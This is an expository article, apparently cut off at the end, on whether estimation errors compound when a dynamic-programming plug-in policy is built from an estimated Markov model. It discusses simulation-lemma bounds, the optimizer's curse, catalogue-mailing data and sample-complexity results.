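# Plug-in policies in dynamic programming: whether errors in an estimated model compound over long horizons

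## What a plug-in policy is and what it would mean for errors to compound

Dynamic programming is a method for choosing a series of actions when each action affects both the immediate payoff and the situation in which the next choice is made. It works out the best action in each situation from the values of the situations that may follow, so it needs the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, so they have to be estimated from data. A plug-in policy is the rule for choosing actions that dynamic programming produces when the estimates replace the true probabilities, with no allowance for error. It is also called certainty equivalence, because the decision-maker acts as if the estimates were certain. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace the idea to the dynamic programming literature of the 1950s.

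*Learning to Stop with Surprisingly Few Samples* (Russo, Zeevi and Zhang, 2021) reports the common wisdom that plug-in policies are fragile because estimation errors propagate through the calculation, so that a plan for a thousand periods chains together a thousand slightly wrong forecasts. Yet many statistical analyses find that these policies perform close to the full-information optimum, the best value attainable by someone who knows the true probabilities. The disagreement is partly about the mathematics and partly about which quantity to call the error.

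### A machine to run or repair

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Hardt and Recht illustrate it with an example from Bertsekas, a machine with ten conditions, from 10 (excellent) down to 1 (unable to function). In each period the owner either runs the machine or repairs it. Running it leaves it as it is or makes it worse, with probabilities that depend on its condition. Repairing it returns it to condition 10.

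The state is the machine's condition, the actions are running and repairing it, and the reward is what the owner earns in a period. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "repair at condition 4 or below".

The value of a policy from a given starting state is the expected sum of all future discounted rewards. A reward t periods away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of periods that matter. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 periods. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, mention another interpretation of discounting, in which the process ends with probability 1 − γ in every period. If each reward lies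 between 0 and 1, the largest possible value of a policy is 1/(1 − γ).

The Bellman equation ties the best value in a state to the best values in the states that may come next:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and the sum runs over all next states. Solving the equation gives the optimal value of every state, and the action that attains the maximum is optimal.

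A smaller example is a machine with two conditions, good and worn, and γ = 0.99. A good machine earns 1 per period and wears out with probability 0.1 each time it runs. A worn machine earns 0.8 per period and stays worn until it is repaired. A repair takes one period, during which the machine earns nothing, and makes it good again. The optimal policy is to repair the machine whenever it is worn. Under the Bellman equation, a good machine has a value of about 91.0 and a worn one about 90.1, compared with a largest possible value of 100.

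### The recipe and its data

Now suppose the owner does not know how fast the machine wears out. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) describes the plug-in method, which has three steps.

1. For each state and action, count how often each next state followed.
2. Divide the counts by the number of tries. The resulting frequencies are the estimated transition probabilities, and together with the rewards and the discount factor they make up the estimated model.
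3. Solve the estimated model by dynamic programming, and use the policy that comes out in the real problem.

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, treat the rewards as known, because learning them too would require little extra data. Counting is only one way to take the first two steps. Russo and colleagues study a problem where the distribution is known except for its location, so they estimate that one number by maximum likelihood.

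*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) organises the statistical theory by how data reach the decision-maker. The most convenient source is a sampling simulator, called a generative model in the literature. The owner can ask about any state and action, as often as needed, and receives a random next state each time. A test bench would do this for the machine. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same number of samples for every pair of state and action and compare the total with the number of transition probabilities in the model, which is 200 for ten states and two actions. In large problems, there can be far fewer samples than probabilities.

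Often the only data available are a fixed log, such as a previous owner's maintenance records. If that owner always repaired the machine at condition 5, the records contain nothing about running it at condition 3, and more records of the same kind will not help. Coverage means how well the data include the states a policy will reach and the actions it will take there.

The decision-maker may also have to learn during the first periods of the real problem. In a scheme called explore-then-commit, the decision-maker gathers data for an initial stretch and follows the plug-in policy for the rest. Gathering data then means giving up opportunities. For example, a seller who watches the first N offers to learn the market forgoes all N of them.

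### How far the estimated model is from the truth

Model error is the distance between the estimated and true one-step probabilities or rewards. For probabilities, it is usually measured by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. Suppose the good machine wears out in two of ten tries, so the estimated probabilities of staying good and wearing out are 0.8 and 0.2. The true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the L1 distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

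Total variation is half the L1 distance, so it is 0.1 in this example. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Lobel and Parr use the overlap, which is one minus the total variation. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome, here 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Bounds in this literature can differ by a factor of two only because one author measures model error in L1 and another in total variation.

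### Forecasts, values and decisions

An error of 0.1 in the wear probability has consequences of three different sizes, depending on what one asks of the model.

One can use the estimated model to forecast a trajectory, the actual sequence of states. Under the estimated model, a good machine has an 11 percent chance of running ten periods without wearing out, while the true chance is 35 percent. For twenty periods, the chances are about 1 percent and 12 percent. The error in forecasting the state at a single date can also grow as the date gets more distant, but only up to a limit. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which considers agents that compare candidate actions by simulating them, shows that the total variation distance between the distributions of the real and simulated states after H steps is at most H times the one-step error, and never more than 1.

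Value error is the difference between what a fixed policy earns in the estimated model and what it earns in reality. For example, the policy of repairing a worn machine is worth 83.5 from the good state in the estimated model but 91.0 in reality, so the value error is 7.5.

If the model is used only to choose actions, the relevant error is policy loss, which is how much less the plug-in policy earns in reality than the full-information optimum. In this case it is zero. The estimated model undervalues the machine, but repairing a worn machine is still the best action in it, and remains so for any estimated wear probability below about 0.24. An owner would therefore lose nothing by using the model to choose between running and repairing, even though it predicts breakdowns badly.

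Chen and colleagues treat the last two quantities as separate tasks, value estimation and policy learning. Lobel and Parr show that if a bound on value error holds for every policy, the policy loss is at most twice that bound. By construction, the plug-in policy does at least as well in the estimated model as the truly optimal policy. It can do worse in reality only if the model undervalues the optimal policy or overvalues the plug-in policy, and each of these mistakes is a value error. A large value error does not imply a large policy loss, which can be anywhere from zero to the upper bound. An accurate value estimate for one fixed policy also does not guarantee an accurate estimate for the plug-in policy, because the plug-in policy is chosen with the same data that produced the model. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this makes the plug-in policy's estimated value a biased estimate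 of its real value.

The loss depends on whether estimation errors change the ranking of actions. In *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) use this to explain why a policy can perform well before the values behind it are accurate, since the decision-maker uses the values only to compare actions. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* notes that the choice cannot change if this gap exceeds twice the value error.

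That condition is sufficient but far from necessary, as the machine example shows. In the worn state, repairing now is worth only 0.10 more than running for one more period and then repairing. The value error is more than seventy times that difference, but the ranking of the two actions stays the same because the wrong wear probability lowers both estimated values by almost the same amount.

With three wear-outs in ten tries, the estimate is 0.3, the ranking flips, and the plug-in policy never repairs the worn machine. From the good state it earns 81.8 instead of 91.0. If the true wear probability is 0.1, three or more wear-outs in ten tries happen about 7 percent of the time. The estimate is wrong much more often, about 61 percent of the time, because it is right only when there is exactly one wear-out. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the ten tries, the policy loss is about 0.6, less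 than 1 percent of the optimum.

There is a general reason to expect something like this. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) observes that a wrong choice loses more value when the action gap is large, but is also less likely. This suggests that most of the loss comes from gaps about as large as the noise in the estimates. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) makes the same point, but warns that errors can spread from state to state through the calculation, and that a clearly inferior action may look best because it leads to a region where the estimated values are badly wrong.

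The cost of the mistake is small only for a single choice. Running the worn machine for one extra period costs 0.10, but a policy that makes this mistake in every period incurs a total cost of about 10 from the worn state over an effective horizon of 100 periods. This is one way errors can compound, and it doesn't require the forecasts to drift.

When actions vary continuously, as prices and order quantities do, there is almost never a gap in value between the best action and the rest that would keep small errors from changing the choice, because actions arbitrarily close to the best one are almost as good. Any error then shifts the chosen action a little. Wang and colleagues show that the resulting loss in value depends on how steeply value falls as the action moves away from the best one, and on how smoothly the estimation error varies between neighbouring actions.

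### Ways to state a loss

The simplest way to state a policy's loss is in reward units. In a theorem, an ε-optimal policy is one whose value is within ε of the optimum from every starting state. The same ε is a stricter requirement when the horizon is longer. A loss of 1 is a tenth of the largest possible value when γ = 0.9 and a thousandth when γ = 0.999.

Dividing the loss by the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), removes this effect. Hardt and Recht include this division in their definition of value by multiplying the sum of rewards by 1 − γ, which turns value into a kind of average reward per period. Russo and colleagues instead divide the loss by the optimal value, which gives the relative loss, the share of the attainable value that the decision-maker forgoes. The two measures are close when the optimal value is near the largest possible value, but they differ widely when good outcomes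 are rare. If the best policy is worth 5 and the largest possible value is 100, a loss of 1 is 1 percent by the first measure and 20 percent by the second.

For the owner who leaves the worn machine unrepaired, a longer horizon changes the picture in one unit and hardly at all in another:

| Loss from the good state, estimated wear probability 0.3 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| In reward units | 9.2 | 107 |
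| As a share of the largest possible value | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| As a share of the optimum | 10.1% | 11.8% |

A claim that errors compound therefore needs a unit and a statement of whether the model error or the amount of data stays fixed as the horizon grows.

### Three positions

The traditional view is that small model errors accumulate over a long horizon, and that a plug-in policy therefore needs very accurate probabilities when γ is close to 1. The best-known formal result supporting this view is the simulation lemma, whose original bound on value error grows with the square of the effective horizon.

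By contrast, some researchers in statistics argue that in discounted problems sampling errors largely average out, and that the plug-in policy uses its data about as well as any method could. Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind even for samples too small to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. Li and colleagues extend it to even smaller samples by slightly modifying the plug-in method.

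Russo and colleagues go further for optimal stopping, where the only decision is when to accept an offer. They argue that very few observations can be enough. In their model, the number required grows only with the square of the logarithm of the effective horizon, and one observation is enough when extreme offers are sufficiently common.

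## The case that small model errors accumulate

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes the solutions of Markov decision problems as of limited practical use because they are so sensitive to estimated parameters. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, make a similar claim about the transition probabilities. Two mechanisms could justify this distrust of plug-in policies. Small errors in every period's forecast may add up over a long horizon, and a planner who picks the policy with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

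### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma puts the first mechanism into a formula. It limits the value error of a fixed policy in terms of the model error. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that each estimated reward is within e_R of the true one, and that the L1 distance between estimated and true transition probabilities is at most e_T for every state and action. Then, for every policy and every starting state,

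value error ≤ e_R/(1 − γ) + γ·e_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The proof is short. Write V for the policy's true value and V̂ for its value in the estimated model. Each satisfies a Bellman equation without the maximum, because the policy already fixes the action. Subtracting one equation from the other and regrouping gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + γ·Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)]·V(s′) + γ·Σ P̂(s′|s)·[V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

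1. The difference in rewards is at most e_R.
2. The middle sum is the cost of sending probability to the wrong next states. At most e_T/2 of the probability can go astray, and the values of two states can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γ·e_T/(2(1 − γ)).
3. The last sum is a discounted average of the value errors in the next states. If D is the largest value error in any state, it is at most γ·D.

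Together these give D ≤ e_R + γ·e_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γ·D. Subtracting γ·D from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), enters the transition term twice. A single wrong transition can affect all future rewards, which are worth up to 1/(1 − γ). The same mistake can also recur in every period, which adds the second factor of 1/(1 − γ) through the final division. An error in the rewards recurs too, but each time it affects only one period's reward, so its term contains the horizon once. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* treats a case where recurrence is the only source of growth. The agent receives a single score between 0 and 1 after H simulated steps, so the maximum loss from a wrong transition does not rise with H, and the bound on value error grows at most in proportion to H.

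With exact rewards, a tenfold increase in the effective horizon multiplies the lemma's bound by about a hundred. Keeping the bound at the same number of reward units then requires probabilities that are about a hundred times as accurate. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so this takes about ten thousand times as much data.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the first version of the lemma, which looks rather different. They were designing an algorithm to explore an unknown environment and needed to know how many visits to a state make the estimates there good enough to plan with. In their proof, they considered whole paths of T steps, set aside those that use very rare transitions, and compared the probabilities of the rest in the two models. If the one-step probabilities agree to within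 a factor of 1 ± Δ, the errors compound along the path, and the path probabilities agree to within a factor of (1 ± Δ)^T.

Under this argument, the number of visits required per state grows with the fourth power of N·T·G/ε, where N is the number of states, G the largest possible return over T steps and ε the tolerated error. In a discounted problem, T is the effective horizon times a logarithmic factor, and G can be as large as T. For a fixed ε, the requirement therefore grows with at least the eighth power of the effective horizon. A polynomial bound of any degree was enough to prove Kearns and Singh's theorem.

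Later authors replaced this with the version that has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, which is still in common use. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) presents it as the standard lemma. In *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) take it to mean that value error grows with the square of the horizon. They use a closely related bound to explain why some researchers run a learned simulator for fewer than ten steps at a time.

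Luo and colleagues also point out that the lemma requires the largest model error over all states and actions, which is hard to measure in practice. The related bound instead uses the average error over the data and a measure of how far the evaluated policy departs from the one that gathered the data. Both quantities appear under a square root, and both are still multiplied by the square of the effective horizon.

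### From value error to policy loss

Lobel and Parr argue that policy loss is at most twice the largest value error. With exact rewards, the lemma then implies that policy loss is at most γ·e_T/(1 − γ)².

For the two-condition machine with an estimated wear probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, e_T is 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the lemma bounds the value error by 990 and the policy loss by 1,980, although no policy can earn more than 100. The actual value error was 7.5, and the policy loss was zero.

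### Misplacing more than all of the probability

A bound of 990 on a quantity that cannot exceed 100 means the proof counts something more than once. Lobel and Parr trace this to the recursion. In every period, it allows the model to send another e_T/2 of the probability to the wrong states, as if none had been misplaced before. After t periods, the lemma has in effect allowed for a misplaced share of t·e_T/2. With e_T = 0.02, that share is 100% after 100 periods and 200% after 200.

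Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and estimated distributions. From any state, the one-step distributions overlap by at least 1 − e_T/2, so each period preserves at least that fraction of the remaining overlap. After t periods, the overlap is at least (1 − e_T/2)^t. With e_T = 0.02, this lower bound is 37 percent after 100 periods and 13 percent after 200, and it keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

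The step from probabilities to values is then simple. On the overlapping part, the real and estimated rewards differ by at most e_R. On the rest, the worst possibility is that one process earns 1 while the other earns nothing. The expected rewards at date t thus differ by at most 1 − (1 − e_R)·(1 − e_T/2)^t. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R)/(1 − γ(1 − e_T/2))

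This bound never exceeds the largest possible value. When the rewards are exact, the older bound is 1 + γ·(e_T/2)/(1 − γ) times as large. The older bound is therefore nearly as tight when the misplaced probability times the effective horizon is well below 1, but much looser when that product is large. Lobel and Parr describe the older bound as the linear approximation to theirs at zero model error.

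The correction removes the absurd numbers, but much of the folklore about compounding errors still holds. For a very accurate model, the worst-case value error grows with the square of the horizon. For a less accurate model, the growth slows, but only because the error is already close to its maximum possible size.

### An option that seems to end

Lobel and Parr show that their bound is tight, because a two-state example attains it. In the true model, the process never leaves the state it starts in, and the reward per period is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. In the estimated model, the first state's reward is only 1 − e_R, and the process moves from it to the second with probability e_T/2 each period. The transition error then acts like extra discounting, replacing γ with γ(1 − e_T/2).

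Suppose the rewards are exact and e_T is 0.02. The planner can choose an option that yields a reward of 1 per period forever, but in the estimated model that option has a 1 percent chance of ending each period. The alternative is a safe option that yields 0.6 per period forever, and the model describes it correctly.

| γ | True value of the option | Estimated value | Older bound on the value error | Value of the safe option | Policy loss |
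|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 99 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 9,990 | 600 | 400 |

The model error is the same in all three rows, and only the horizon differs. However patient the planner is, the estimated value cannot exceed 100, because something with a 1 percent chance of ending each period lasts 100 periods on average, while the true value has no such limit. At γ = 0.9 the error hardly matters, because little of the value lies far enough ahead for an ending to affect it. Once the effective horizon passes about 68 periods, the plug-in planner switches to the safe option and loses 40 percent of the attainable value.

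The machine has a larger model error than this option, but the error does less damage because much less is at stake. When an option ends, the planner loses all future value, whereas a worn machine is worth only about 0.8 less than a good one in the estimated model, since a repair takes a single period. Moving 0.1 of the probability from good to worn therefore lowers the value by about 0.08 per period of good running. Over 91 such periods, after discounting, this accounts for the value error of 7.5.

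### When both values are wrong

The safe option has the correct value in the estimated model, so only the undervalued option contributes to the loss. The loss can be larger if the model also overvalues the safe option. Mastin and Jaillet (2012) analysed this case in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*.

Their argument works backwards from the last period. Let k be the total variation error, which is e_T/2. In each period the value error is at most γ times the sum of two parts: k times the largest value still attainable, and 1 − k times the error from the following period. The reasoning is that an adversary who shifts k of the probability to the most valuable state has only 1 − k left to carry the errors from later periods. This is the same insight as the shrinking overlap, twelve years before Lobel and Parr. With rewards of at most 1 and an infinite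 horizon, it gives

policy loss ≤ 2γk/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − k)))

which is exactly twice Lobel and Parr's bound on value error when the rewards are exact. For an undiscounted problem with T stages and a final reward, Mastin and Jaillet obtain

policy loss ≤ (2/k)·[k(T + 1) − 1 + (1 − k)^(T+1)]

For very small k, the bound is close to k·T(T + 1), so it also grows roughly with the square of the horizon. With k = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when T is 9, and 73 out of a possible 100 when T is 99.

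Mastin and Jaillet also construct a problem that attains the undiscounted bound. The planner makes only one real decision, choosing between path A and path B at the start. In every later period on path A, there is a probability k of reaching a state that gives the maximum reward for the rest of the horizon, but the estimated model assigns this probability to a worthless state. On path B, the process has a probability k of reaching a worthless state, which the estimated model assigns to the best state instead. Smaller rewards along path A make the two paths' estimated values equal, so a negligible bonus for starting on path B makes the planner choose it and forgo all the rewards of path A. The construction works for T up to (1 − k)/k, or 99 stages when k is 0.01.

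The ending option can produce the same failure. Suppose the safe option is replaced by one that actually never pays anything but is estimated to have a 1.1 percent chance per period of turning into a permanent income of 1. Suppose also that the good option is estimated to have a 1.1 percent chance per period of ending. At γ = 0.99, the worthless option has an estimated value of 52 and the good one 48, so the plug-in planner chooses the worthless option and loses the entire achievable value of 100.

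Such examples depend on the direction of the errors as well as their size. Period after period, the estimated model must be too pessimistic about the states the best policy visits and too optimistic about those its rival visits. Mastin and Jaillet concede that problems this bad are unlikely to arise in practice. They suggest that the natural next step is to treat the transition probabilities as random variables with known distributions.

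### Choosing the highest estimate

A planner compares many policies and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. A policy is more likely to be chosen if its estimate happens to be too high, so even when the estimates are right on average, the chosen policy can be expected to do worse than its estimate on average. This is the optimizer's curse, for which Smith and Winkler (2007) give revised figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

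*Optimizer's curse* quotes a basic example from the original article, in which three options are all truly worth zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a planner who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

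The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler estimate the disappointment at 0.54, and the planner picks the best option 73 percent of the time. The original article gave the disappointment as 0.22 because of a simulation error. At two standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.21 and the planner picks the best option 92 percent of the time. At three, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent.

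Disappointment is a value error, though, and it can be large even when the policy loss is zero. It is greatest when all the options are equally good, in which case no choice causes a loss. The curse is a good reason to distrust the value that a plug-in calculation gives for its own policy, but a weaker reason to distrust the policy itself.

In dynamic programming, the Bellman equation for every state takes a maximum, and each exaggerated value feeds into the values of the states that lead to it. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) illustrate the bias with a problem that has one state and two actions, each with a true mean reward of zero. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the planner has 100 observations of each action, the higher of the two estimated means is 0.056 on average. A planner who expects this reward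 every period will value the problem at 5.6 when γ is 0.99 and at 56 when γ is 0.999. The true value is zero in both cases, and the policy loss is also zero because the two actions are equally good.

### A mail-order company's data

Mannor and colleagues went on to measure these effects in real data from the women's clothing division of a mail-order company. On each of 133 mailing dates over six years, the company had to decide which customers should get a catalogue. The records covered about 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations, each covering one customer in one mailing period. Mannor and colleagues sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought something, how many items they had bought and how much they had paid per item. The actions were to mail or not to mail, and the reward was the profit on any purchase less the cost of mailing.

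With so much data, they could treat the model estimated from all the customers as the truth and measure how much models estimated from smaller samples differed from it. They began with the company's existing policy and a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing period. Under the full-data model, the policy's value averaged over the states was $28.54 per customer. They then divided the data into 250 samples of about 657,000 observations each and estimated the policy's value from each sample. The estimates averaged $28.65, with a standard deviation of $0.97. The estimated transition probabilities were off by only 0.0006 on average, yet the 95 percent interval for the value ran from $26.59 to $30.49.

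The average is slightly too high because value is not a linear function of the transition probabilities, so errors that cancel in the probabilities do not cancel in the value. Suppose the ending option has a true 1 percent chance of ending each period, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent. At γ = 0.99 the estimated value is 100 or 34, which averages 67, while the true value is 50. At γ = 0.9 the same errors raise the average by less than 1 percent. Mannor and colleagues show that this bias is inversely proportional to the number of observations, while the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so in large samples the random spread matters more than the bias.

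They also computed plug-in policies. Optimising on the full data gave a policy worth $33.59 per customer, about $5 more than the existing one. When they optimised on about 1 percent of the data and valued the resulting policy on the rest, the estimate from the 1 percent sample was too high by about 6.3 percent of the optimum. Valuing the policy on a separate sample removes this bias, known as the optimizer's curse, but cannot recover the value lost by choosing a slightly suboptimal policy.

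The table shows how the results vary with the discount factor. The middle columns are for the existing policy, estimated from about 1 percent of the data, and the last two are for plug-in policies computed from 20 percent of the data.

| γ | Effective horizon (mailing periods) | Existing policy: bias | Existing policy: standard deviation | Plug-in policy: overvaluation | Plug-in policy: policy loss |
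|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12% | 3.57% | 1.19% | 0.64% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.14% | 3.37% | 1.66% | 0.84% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.19% | 3.26% | 1.83% | 0.96% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.42% | 3.33% | 1.59% | 0.87% |
| 0.991 | 111 | 0.99% | 3.88% | 1.14% | 0.69% |
| 0.996 | 250 | 2.38% | 5.26% | 0.42% | 0.38% |

The bias in the value of the existing policy grows about twentyfold from the shortest horizon to the longest, and the standard deviation rises by about half. Policy loss, however, stays below 1 percent of the optimum throughout and is lowest at the longest horizon.

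These conditions favour a plug-in policy. The problem has only 64 states, the samples contain millions of observations, and Mannor and colleagues drew individual observations at random instead of whole customer histories, so the data fit the Markov assumption by design. They add that using the same data to value both the plug-in policy and the optimal one probably makes the loss look smaller than it is. Even so, the last column shows little sign of compounding.

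### Errors of a given size and errors from a sample

The simulation lemma and the bounds of Mastin and Jaillet cover every model within a given distance of the truth, whatever the source of its errors. Some examples attain the tight bounds, so nobody can improve on those bounds without assuming more about the errors, and the folklore that small errors accumulate is correct in the worst case. If a planner knows only that each transition distribution is within 1 percentage point of the truth in total variation, a loss of 40 percent is possible at an effective horizon of 100 but not at an effective horizon of 10.

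However, data give a planner more information than how far the estimated model is from the true one. If the option in the example never ends, no data will show it ending, so an estimate from counts will put the chance of ending at exactly zero. The plug-in planner will then choose correctly at every horizon. It would go wrong in that example only if there were some other source of error, such as a mistaken assumption.

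Counting can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the option really does end with a chance of 1 percent per period, so that the safe option is better at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. In 100 observed periods, there is a 37 percent chance that no ending occurs. The planner then concludes that the option lasts for ever and takes it. The average policy loss, as a share of the optimum, depends on the horizon and on the amount of data:

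| Observed periods | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | less than 0.01% |

With 100 observations, sampling error alone does far more harm at the longer horizon, much as the folklore predicts. With 1,000 observations, it does more harm at the shorter one. At γ = 0.999, the option is so much worse than the safe one that a single observed ending is enough to rule it out, and the chance of seeing no ending in 1,000 observations is 1 in 23,000. At γ = 0.99, the two options are closer in value, and the planner still picks the wrong one about 13 percent of the time.

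## The case that sampling errors largely average out in discounted problems

The statistical case for the plug-in policy rests on the fact that frequencies counted from data are wrong in random directions, whereas the worst-case examples need errors that all bias the planner in the same direction. The standard setting has S states, A actions and known rewards between 0 and 1. A simulator samples n random next states for every state-action pair, and the question is how large n must be for the plug-in policy to be ε-optimal with high probability.

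### The error identity

The simplest case is a policy that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Let P be the table of its true transition probabilities, with one row for each state, and let V be the list of its true values. P̂ and V̂ are the same quantities in the estimated model. The value error is then

V̂ − V = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P̂ − P) V

The proof of the simulation lemma starts from the same equation but replaces each term with its largest possible size. Here the terms stay exact, and each has a plain meaning:

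- (P̂ − P)V is the one-step error. For each state, it is the average true value of the n sampled next states minus the average under the true probabilities.
- (I − γP̂)⁻¹ equals I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + …, which counts discounted visits. It gives the expected number of visits to each state in the estimated model, where a visit t periods away counts as γ to the power t. The visits from any starting state add up to 1/(1 − γ).
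- The γ in front is there because the next state's value arrives one period later.

The value error is therefore the sum of the one-step errors, each weighted by how often the policy visits the state where it occurs. For the two-condition machine with an estimated wear probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the one-step error in the good state is 0.091, and the policy makes 83.5 discounted visits to that state in the estimated model. The product of these two numbers and γ is the value error of 7.5.

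Since V doesn't depend on the data, the one-step error is an ordinary sampling error in an average. Only that average has to be accurate, so the individual probabilities can be badly wrong. Suppose an action leads to any of 10,000 states with equal probability, and the owner draws 100 samples. The estimated distribution puts about 1 percent on each of 100 or so states and nothing on the others. Its L1 distance from the true distribution is about 1.98, out of a maximum of 2. Yet if the values of the next states have a standard deviation of 5, their average over 100 draws is off by only about 0.5.

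### Two ways to add up the noise

A simple count takes the worst case for each factor. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the average over n draws is off by at most about 1/((1 − γ)√n). If every state had an error of this size, all with the same sign, the sum over the effective horizon would be 1/((1 − γ)²√n). Bringing this below ε takes

n ≈ 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples per pair, leaving out constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible value, that is 1,000,000 samples.

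Even this crude sample count grows with the same power of the horizon as the count from the simulation lemma, but it is far smaller when there are many states. The L1 distance between a distribution over S states and its estimate from n samples can be of order √(S/n), so a planner who relies on the lemma needs about S times as many samples.

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, improved the count by looking at how uncertain the next state's value can be in period after period. A coin toss that decides the whole future has the largest possible variance, but it can happen only once, because nothing uncertain remains afterwards. An equation that goes back to Sobel's work of 1982 makes this exact. The return is the sum of discounted rewards that the policy actually collects on one run, and V(s) is its mean. For a fixed policy,

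Var(return from s) = γ²·Var(V(s′)) + γ²·Σ P(s′|s)·Var(return from s′)

The first term is the uncertainty about where the next step leads, and the second is the uncertainty about everything after that. The equation has the form of a Bellman equation with the one-step variance in place of the reward. Expanding it repeatedly shows that the one-step variances, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the return.

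The return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most of order 1/(1 − γ)². The crude count allows that much variance in every single period. In fact it is a budget for all the periods together, so over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) periods the average one-step variance is at most of order 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the typical one-step standard deviation is then about 10 instead of 100. Adding up the smaller errors over the horizon gives a value error of about 1/((1 − γ)^1.5·√n), and the requirement falls to

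n ≈ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²)

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this is 10,000 samples per pair, a hundredth of the crude count.

The identity is based on visits in the estimated model, but the one-step variances belong to the real one, so the proof has to account for the difference. Azar and colleagues show that the two models' variances are close, but their correction is small only when ε is below 1, so their theorem on estimating the optimal values is limited to that range.

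These formulas describe how the need for data grows, but they are poor guides to how much data to collect. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012), the conference version of the work, gives explicit constants. For a machine with ten conditions and two actions, γ = 0.99, ε close to 1 and 95 percent confidence, the bound with those constants is about 576 million samples per pair, compared with 1 million from the bare formula.

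### A policy chosen with the same data

The policy loss is at most the value error of the truly optimal policy plus that of the plug-in policy. The optimal policy is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the sample, so the argument above applies to it. The plug-in policy is computed from the sample, so its values V in the identity also depend on the sample. The standard inequalities for the sampling error of an average assume that the numbers being averaged are fixed, so they don't apply to the plug-in policy's one-step error.

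Accurate estimates of the optimal values do not by themselves guarantee a good policy. A planner who picks the action that looks best under values accurate to within ε can lose up to about ε/(1 − γ), because the same mistake can recur in every period. Estimating the values accurately enough to offset this loss raises the sample requirement to 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²).

Another remedy is to prove that the estimated model gives accurate values for all policies at once, so that it doesn't matter which one the planner picks. With S states and A actions, there are A^S policies that assign one action to each state. Covering all of them multiplies the number of samples needed by roughly the natural logarithm of A^S, which is 6,931 for 10,000 states and two actions.

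Azar and colleagues found an argument that needs fewer samples, but it works only for very small ε. They split V into the optimal values, which are fixed, and the difference between the optimal values and those of the plug-in policy, which depends on the data. They bound this difference using the L1 distance between the real and estimated probabilities. That distance has to be small, so n, the number of samples per state-action pair, must be at least about S/(1 − γ)². With 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, the guarantee requires about 100 million samples per pair.

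Agarwal and colleagues removed the dependence on S with a device that they apply to one state at a time:

1. Pick a state s and turn it into a dead end, where the process stays for ever and earns (1 − γ)u per period. Its value is then exactly u under every policy.
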